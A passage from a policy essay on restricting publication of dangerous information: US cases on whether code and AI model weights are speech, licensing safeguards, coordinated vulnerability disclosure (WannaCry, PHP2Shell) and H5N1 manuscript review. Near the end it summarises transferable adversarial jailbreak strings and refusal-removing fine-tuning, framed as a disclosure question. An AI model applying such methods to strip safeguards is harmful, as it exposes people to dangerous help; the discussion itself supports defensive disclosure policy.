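The court cases closest to the problem of weights concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. The appeals court for the western states ruled two to one in his favour. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to state and test their ideas, but it expressed no view on object code, the version that computers run. It also found that the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few procedural protections. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could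 rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to put similar code on his website. Officials had told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence but would need one for an electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers use much as musicians use a score. It then sent the case back to a lower court for intermediate scrutiny, a test under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than necessary. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court treated both source code and object code as speech between programmers, but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program made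 a computer do. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them.

The gun files came back to court after New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute them to people in the state who lack a manufacturer's licence. The company's challenge moved through several courts for years before the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled on 12 February 2026 (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Judge Krause, writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), rejected the idea that all code is speech. She noted that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it. She also rejected the comparison between code and music, because a score has no purely functional use.

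Under this ruling, whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts are to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain which files the law restricted or what ideas they conveyed. The complaint only listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value. The trial court had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey had imposed a prior restraint.

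In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*, which treated function as relevant only to how much protection code gets. They also point out that a federal court in Florida adopted the five-part test within two weeks. New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, but the Court asked for a response and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the docket (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). At the start of December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

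### Are weights speech?

The argument that they are runs roughly as follows:

1. Code can be speech when people use it to share ideas.
2. A language model is built from human writing and models how people express themselves. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal publication, concludes that such models have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves, though it admits that the point is contestable.
3. Developers make expressive choices when they build a model. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, counts the selection of training data, the goals of alignment and the design of guardrails as editorial control, which the Supreme Court protected for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*.
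4. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, so the public has an interest in what a model can tell it.
5. A government that bans a model because of what it might tell people is therefore restricting speech for its content. It must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a spam filter also learns from human writing, and few people would consider the filter speech in the way an essay is. The argument from editorial control applies better to a model's tone and refusals than to its skill at breaking into computers, which the developer may not have chosen to express at all. In addition, Barthold is defending a model's outputs, and extending that defense to the file that produces them requires a further step.

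*Bernstein* protected source code because cryptographers read it. Rozenshtein (2024) makes the opposing argument about weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, saying that they function mainly as machine-readable instructions.

Salib (2024) argues that a model's answers are not anyone's speech, which would defeat the argument that the file is speech because the answers are. ChatGPT can produce almost any idea, including many that neither its developer nor its user ever had, so in his view its answers don't communicate the developer's thoughts any more than a child's speech expresses the parents' views. If neither the file nor the answers are protected speech, a ban on distributing the file regulates a product.

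Salib thinks a law that burdens AI would still get some First Amendment review, because people use AI to speak and to learn. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, that review is likely to be deferential, often intermediate scrutiny, and limits on models with hazardous capabilities would probably pass.

The product argument is weakened by the fact that some people do read weights. Researchers need them to study how models work. A developer who released a model for that purpose, and documented it, could answer the Third Circuit's questions about purpose and audience far better than Defense Distributed did. The government's reason for objecting to a model also matters. If it fears that the model can attack a power company's network by itself, it is objecting to a function, but if it fears that the model explains how to grow a dangerous virus,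 it is objecting to information, and calling the file a product doesn't entirely change that.

For a release to the general public, the product argument currently seems stronger, particularly in the Third Circuit. But it covers only the weights. A paper explaining how the developer trained the model is ordinary scientific speech, and a ban on publishing it would have to meet the full 1971 standard.

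The statute the government uses can impose further limits. The emergency law behind many American sanctions bars the president from controlling "informational materials", as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. The company that sued over the June 2026 Claude order argued that the model counted as such material. Export law's only similar limit is its exemption for published material.

### Licensing with safeguards

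American law allows some licensing of speech. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction because of the board's procedures, which left it to the exhibitor to sue and did not guarantee a quick decision. The Court held that a censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must rule promptly.

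The Supreme Court later held that permits unrelated to the content of speech, such as those for large gatherings in a park, do not need all of these safeguards. If weights are merely a product, Congress could probably leave the safeguards out of a licensing system for them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any such system should have First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would give the system a better chance in court however judges resolve that question, and would make it harder for officials to block a model because they dislike its politics.

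Under *Freedman*'s rules, an agency might have 30 days to test a model and then have to approve it or ask a judge to stop the release. The agency would have to prove the danger, and to do so convincingly it would need to show what the model adds to those already available. Otherwise it might have to drop its case, as the government did in *Progressive* after similar information was published elsewhere.

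Deadlines are more awkward for weights than for films. If the developer may publish when the agency misses a deadline, a clerical failure can lead to a permanent release. If silence counts as refusal, the agency can block a model by doing nothing, which is the abuse *Freedman* was meant to prevent. A judge could grant a short extension when early tests look alarming, but long delays would hurt developers badly, because even if they won after a year in court, their models would be outdated.

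### The European approach

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and information in Article 11 and scientific research in Article 13. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court asks whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit.

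European judges would have less need to settle whether weights are speech or a product. A ban would also limit the developer's freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter protects separately, so judges could weigh the restriction in either case. They also start with less suspicion of prior restraint. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides how judges read the Charter, permits prior restraint but examines it very carefully.

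In 1991, for example, that court ruled on injunctions that had stopped two British newspapers from printing allegations from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. It accepted the injunctions up to July 1987, when the book went on sale in the United States, but found that keeping them after that violated the newspapers' freedom of expression.

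## Timed disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Security researchers often delay publishing their findings even though no court orders them to. They may wait months while a software maker fixes a flaw, but they give up little because their findings will still be published.

A delay of this kind could also make some AI models safer to release. If a model might help people break into computers, the owners of those computers can repair them before the model comes out. Whether they finish in time depends on how quickly people find flaws, write fixes and install them, and software security specialists have decades of experience with all three.

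### Three ways to handle a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as reveal a customer database. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

Under full disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability publishes everything immediately. Many researchers favoured this in the 1990s because software makers tended to ignore private reports. Users can at least switch off the affected program, but attackers get the details before a fix exists.

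Under non-disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells neither the software's maker nor the public. Intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can use them to spy, and brokers buy flaws to resell. If somebody else finds the same flaw, users have no defence.

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. How long the finder should wait depends mostly on whether an attacker is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. A long wait does little harm if that's very unlikely, but every extra day of secrecy hurts users if attackers are already using the flaw.

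### From report to installation

A coordinated case begins when the finder sends the maker a private report, ideally with steps to reproduce the problem. If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects dozens of companies, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates.

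The maker then has to confirm the flaw, which takes work because many reports are wrong. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the process for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. A team member tries to reproduce each reported problem before anyone gives a verdict. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) counts 15 published flaws between 1 July and 21 October 2026, against more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Researchers using AI now send the team far more reports than it used to get.

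Once the maker has confirmed the flaw, it writes and tests a fix. It may share the fix early with large customers under an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until an agreed date. On that date it releases the patch and an advisory, a notice describing the flaw and the version users should install. The founder of Drupal, a program for running websites, describes this routine in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* and says the timing can give site owners a fair chance to protect themselves. However, nobody in the process can make site owners install the update.

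Makers can be slow to fix flaws, so finders and coordinators set deadlines. The best known are those of CERT/CC and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Since 11 September 2026, makers selling in the EU have also had reporting deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices.

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline |
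|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First report to the maker | Publication after 45 days, with or without a fix |
| Project Zero, ordinary flaw | Report to the maker | 90 days for a fix, and details 30 days after a fix that arrives in time |
| Project Zero, flaw already under attack | Report to the maker | 7 days for a fix, and details 30 days after a fix that arrives in time |
| Cyber Resilience Act, flaw already under attack | Maker learns of the attacks | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a remedy is available |

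CERT/CC and Project Zero both allow some exceptions. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details. It hoped this would help companies that build on the product prepare.

The EU reports go to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public, although the maker must also warn affected users. In October 2023 dozens of security experts objected to the draft law because governments would collect details of flaws that nobody had fixed, and spies or thieves might get hold of them. The final version lets a national team delay passing a report on for security reasons. The duty applies only once someone is exploiting a flaw, so it doesn't force a maker to report every flaw it finds. (The EU AI Act has separate incident reports for the most capable AI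 models.)

### What a deadline does

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of disclosure deadlines. In the model, a software maker pays more to write a fix quickly because it has to pull programmers off other work. Users suffer most of the damage from attacks, and the maker suffers only part of it, for instance through lost sales. Without a deadline, the maker therefore takes longer than is best for society as a whole. Publishing the vulnerability brings more attacks and raises the maker's own losses, so a publication deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry.

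A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that writing a fix in *t* days costs the maker $3.6 million divided by *t*. Attacks cost $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because an attacker may still find it, and $4,000 a day once it is public. The maker bears a quarter of that damage. Everyone installs the fix as soon as it comes out.

On day *t*, taking one more day over the fix saves the maker about 3,600,000/*t*² dollars. The maker finishes when this saving falls to the cost of the extra day. While the flaw is secret, that cost is $250, so the maker finishes when 3,600,000/*t*² = 250, on day 120. Once the flaw is public, the cost is $1,000, and the maker finishes on day 60.

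| Deadline | Fix arrives | Days public without a fix | Cost of fix | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 0 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 60 | 15 | $60,000 | $105,000 | $165,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |

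A 60-day deadline is best here, and the fix arrives on the day the flaw is published. A 45-day deadline is worse than no deadline, because the maker can't sensibly work faster and attackers get 15 days with a public, unfixed flaw.

Real users don't all install a fix at once, and publication hurts those who haven't. If half the users in the example still lack the fix after day 60, attacks on them cost $2,000 a day, twice what all users together lost while the flaw was secret. Project Zero's 30-day wait after a fix is meant to protect these users, but it helps only partly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

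The evidence that disclosure leads software makers to release patches sooner is fairly good but old. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus and found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Flaws were not disclosed at random, so some of the difference could come from which flaws people chose to publish. Project Zero reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. That drop is also consistent with disclosure speeding up patches, but there was no comparison group without a deadline.

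In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, to study the harm to users from disclosure. They found that attacks jumped when a patch revealed a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined.

### WannaCry, when the fix already existed

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online.

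On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It scrambled files and displayed a demand for payment to restore them. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread that afternoon by registering a web address that the program checked before attacking. Within days, WannaCry had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

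The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry Cyber Attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service and estimated that trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The health service's digital agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. Microsoft no longer supported the older Windows XP for ordinary customers and gave them a free patch only after the attack began.

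Another destructive program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue again on 27 June, more than three months after the patch and six weeks after WannaCry made headlines worldwide.

Anyone who installed the March patch was safe from EternalBlue, however many copies of the exploit were in circulation. But hospitals needed more than the two months they had to install it.

### PHP2Shell, when word leaked early

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP. The worse one involves PHP's limit on how much memory a web request may use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP stopped partway and left incomplete data, which it later treated as complete. An attacker could control the timing by sending a specially built form, and then run any code on the server without a password.

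A PHP developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing an issue found by an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. The PHP Foundation says that every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking older software or forcing changes on many outside developers. The security team had to reach consensus on a fix and couldn't, so the work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure.

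On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the underlying flaw the same day. When two friendly teams find a flaw within a day of each other, it's hard to be confident that no hostile team will find it during a long embargo.

According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, developers proposed a fix on 25 September, 45 days after the first reports, and finished it on 18 October, after changing 390 files. Under CERT/CC's standard 45-day deadline, without an extension, the flaw would have become public on the day they first proposed the fix. Project Zero's 90-day deadline would have given them enough time to finish it.

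The team gave the largest hosting companies advance access and planned a public release for Thursday 22 October. The embargo broke on Tuesday the 20th, when an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of an attack tool leaked, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) also criticises a software supplier for shipping fixes before the agreed time. An early fix protects the supplier's own customers, but it also lets attackers study the change while everyone else is still waiting for the fix.

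At least one attacker knew about the bug before the leak on the 20th. *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, relays Amazon's finding that its honeypots recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker knew, but concluded that "an embargo protects defenders only until someone else finds the same bug."

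Installation was slow again. The security company Qualys estimated that 199,000 of roughly 156 million PHP installations, about 0.13%, had the patch within 12 hours, according to the same newsletter. The advance access for hosting companies may have protected many more websites than this suggests. But PHP released patches only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and many servers run outdated versions, as Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

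Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged on 30 October that coordinated disclosure had worked, because the embargo had largely held and no wave of mass hacking had followed. He also attributed some of this to luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attacks in four countries had still compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government.

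Someone disclosed a related flaw two days after the patches, and PHP's update for it wasn't due until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Repairing the targets first

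Coordinated disclosure can work for the software that a model might attack, but not for the weights themselves, because the people most likely to misuse a model won't install a safer version. A report normally describes one flaw in one product, whereas a model that is good at finding flaws could find thousands, and nobody knows in advance where they are. The obvious way to find them is to let defenders use the model first.

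In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model without putting it on general sale. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before similarly capable models became common. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*).

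PHP had help from both companies. The PHP Foundation scanned the language with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, and Calif's audit was part of Patch the Planet. These tools can help developers search for flaws and check reports faster, but PHP's developers had seen signs of the worst flaw two years earlier and were stuck on how to fix it. Early access would have helped more if it had come with money for programmers and a quicker way to settle disagreements.

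On 14 July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports run by the Treasury and the departments responsible for homeland security and defence. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says the clearinghouse will cut duplicate scanning and tell defenders which flaws to fix first. According to K&L Gates, it collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to CERT/CC's existing disclosure platform. Participation is voluntary. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how companies could take part or how it would protect what they submitted. The main law shielding companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September. A clearinghouse could save a small team like PHP's from reading duplicate reports, but the team would still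 have to write the fixes.

Developers of open weights could also offer early access, by letting defenders use the model on the developer's servers for some months and publishing the weights afterward. Handing out the weights early would be riskier because they could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, however, and an American bank is unlikely to send its private code to a server in China. This problem doesn't arise for code that is already public, such as PHP's.

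Defenders also get a head start without any help from open-weight developers, because open models trail the best hosted ones. The gap is estimated at about three months for late 2026, and anyone with access to those hosted models can use that time.

How much good a head start does is partly arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose defenders find a set of flaws with a new hosted model and fixes are ready at once. Owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. If an open model of equal skill arrives after five months, the share still exposed is

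0.5^(5/2) ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The result is sensitive to both numbers:

| Time to fix half the remaining systems | Open model after 3 months | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 35% | 18% | 3% |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% | 31% |

Even the 18% estimate is optimistic. PHP2Shell took 71 days from report to patch, which would leave only about 81 of the 152 days for installation. At the same pace, roughly 40% of systems would still be exposed when the open model arrived, even if someone had reported the flaw on the first day. Some owners also never install patches. If they own a tenth of systems, the original 18% becomes 26%, and waiting longer can never bring it below 10%.

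Attackers may also get a comparable model before the open one arrives, by stealing weights, for example, or by buying access through a middleman. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before both the attackers' own route and the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which capable attackers find another route, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Fixing half the remaining systems every two months corresponds to a μ of about 4.16. If attackers have no other route, a five-month head start gives 82%, the complement of the 18% above. The result falls to 72% with Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95, which means attackers take about a year on average to find another route.

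The formula also shows when a head start is nearly worthless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would do hardly any better.

Commey built a larger model that compares four policies: keeping a model hosted, releasing it after a head start, releasing it at once with safeguards, and releasing it at once with few restrictions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and a head start in 31%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they shift a lot with the range of assumptions. Permanent hosting, for instance, came out best in 8% of cases under a narrow range and 32% under a wide one. A developer who proposes a head start should say how many defenders will get access and how quickly they will install fixes,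 because the number of months means little without those figures.

A head start helps defenders only if there is something they can fix. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual precedent for releasing a model in steps. The company published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. During those nine months it watched for misuse and built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The fear had been mass-produced fake news, and no software patch could stop readers from believing it. Staged release gave OpenAI useful time to learn about the model but gave the public few defences.

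### Reporting a flaw in an open model

Researchers also find flaws in AI models themselves. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers lag well behind software makers in handling flaw reports from outsiders. They propose a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws, and to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith. They also call for a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

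In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to search for strings of text that make a model answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models, including ChatGPT. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The companies with hosted models could block those particular strings for everyone, but Meta couldn't block them in copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

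The right way to disclose a flaw in an open model depends on who would install a fix. If the flaw is in the software that loads the weights, ordinary coordinated disclosure works, because that software has a maker and users who want it to be safe. If a coding model tends to write insecure programs, honest users also want a remedy. In that case, the finder should tell the developer, the main hosting sites and any large companies known to run the model, then publish after a fairly short deadline. Many others with copies of the model will learn of the problem only from the public notice, and they can then switch versions or check the model's output.

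Timed disclosure is hardest to apply to a new way of getting dangerous help from a model that anyone can download. Copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable to the method, so no deadline will make publishing it safe. The finder could reasonably tell the developer and the makers of similar models, publish the fact that the weakness exists, and keep the working method private for as long as it adds to what is already public. Keeping a method private isn't worth much effort if it only removes a model's refusals, since fine-tuning methods that do this have been public for years.

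## Review of dual-use biological research before publication

Software researchers can usually publish a flaw eventually because somebody can fix it, but biologists often can't count on a fix. If a paper explains how to make a virus more contagious, people stay at risk until they have a vaccine, which may take years to develop and distribute. Governments and scientists have therefore tried to identify dangerous research before publication, and preferably before anyone does the experiment.

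### What reviewers look for, and when

Much of biology is dual-use in the loose sense that somebody could misuse it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, defines a narrower category called dual-use research of concern. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), this is research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" excludes most of biology. For example, a tested recipe for a more contagious flu strain would help a terrorist immediately, while a study of how flu viruses attach to throat cells might help only eventually.

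Review at the funding stage takes place before the experiment starts. Reviewers must guess from the plan alone what the work will produce, but they can still refuse to fund it or ask for a safer design, such as one that uses a weakened strain.

Review during the work is meant to deal with surprises. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. A reviewer might well have seen nothing wrong with their proposal.

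At the manuscript stage, reviewers know exactly what the researchers found. All they can still influence is who gets to read it.

### American rules from 2004 to 2026

The mousepox paper and the anthrax letters that killed five people later in 2001 worried American officials. In 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a microbe easier to spread. It recommended that university biosafety committees review proposals first, and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. The government followed its recommendation to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but did not issue rules for funded research until 2012.

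Many of these rules concern gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities.

| Date | Rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Funding agencies had to check their projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 microbes and toxins |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities and institutes had to identify such work themselves and plan for its risks |
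| January 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Federal departments were to review projects likely to create enhanced versions before funding them |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Merged the earlier rules and covered more microbes |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned such funding and replaced the four earlier policies |

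The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after the president signed the order to replace it. The replacement was due within 120 days and arrived more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The outcomes resemble Fink's list but also include recreating an extinct or eradicated microbe. If work might fall under the ban, the lead scientist and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits, and a single national review body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days. If funded work becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The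 review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.

The policy gives manuscripts much less attention, only suggesting that journals consider stricter review for such papers. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, adds that the policy is not intended to impede publication of basic or applied research.

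Much of this system was still missing in late 2026. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, but neither appears to have been in place in early December. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension of funding for the most dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review body exist. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, confirms that projects flagged under the suspension stay paused. Some infectious disease experts argue in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the policy itself could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

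It is hard to tell how well the earlier rules worked, because nobody counts the dangerous experiments that scientists decided not to propose. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, reports that the federal panel created under the 2017 guidance reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. That could mean scientists had stopped proposing such work, or that funders weren't sending it to the panel. Reason favours the second explanation and points to NIH-funded coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that the panel never saw. The NIH maintained that those experiments didn't meet the definition of work requiring review, which shows that whether an experiment is reviewed depends heavily on who applies the definition.

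### The bird flu papers

The best-known manuscript review concerned H5N1 bird flu. By 2011 the virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Both worked with ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's team modified H5N1, while Kawaoka's built a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder human flu virus. Each team produced a virus that spread between ferrets through the air.

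Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked the NSABB for advice. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the findings, so that health officials would be warned, but leave out details that would let others, including terrorists, make the viruses. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year.

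The plan depended on giving the missing details privately to people who needed them, but there was no system for doing that. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists qualified, in which countries, and how to hold them to secrecy. Because the withheld details would not have counted as published, sending them abroad might have required export licences. The laboratories that most urgently needed them were in places where H5N1 was circulating, such as Indonesia and Egypt. Indonesia had already stopped sharing virus samples for a time in 2007 because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford, and having an American committee decide who could read the results was unlikely to improve relations.

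The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, then revised their manuscripts. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes.

The majority concluded that the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Kawaoka attributed the majority's decision to this second point, saying in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that his team had managed to explain that viruses already in circulation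 needed very few further changes.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as lethal as its parent and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that disease surveillance was good enough to use the information, and thought the information might distract officials from mutations that mattered more in nature. The board's experts could not agree on whether the virus was still deadly, even though they had the finished data and a classified briefing.

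The US government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### A licence to send a manuscript

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. EU rules restricted the export of technology for developing certain dangerous viruses, and the government held that this included his manuscript, so he needed a licence to send it to *Science*, an American journal. Fouchier thought this was censorship, but he applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days.

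Erasmus Medical Center then went to court over whether Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence for his H5N1 manuscript. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, holding that neither the exemption for basic scientific research nor the one for public-domain information covered the manuscript. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

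The Dutch government found a legal way to stop a paper, a power the NSABB never had. It worked because the government required an export licence before publication and had jurisdiction over the author. If the EU put model weights on its control list, a European developer could likewise need a licence before uploading an unpublished model to an American website.

### Horsepox and the journals

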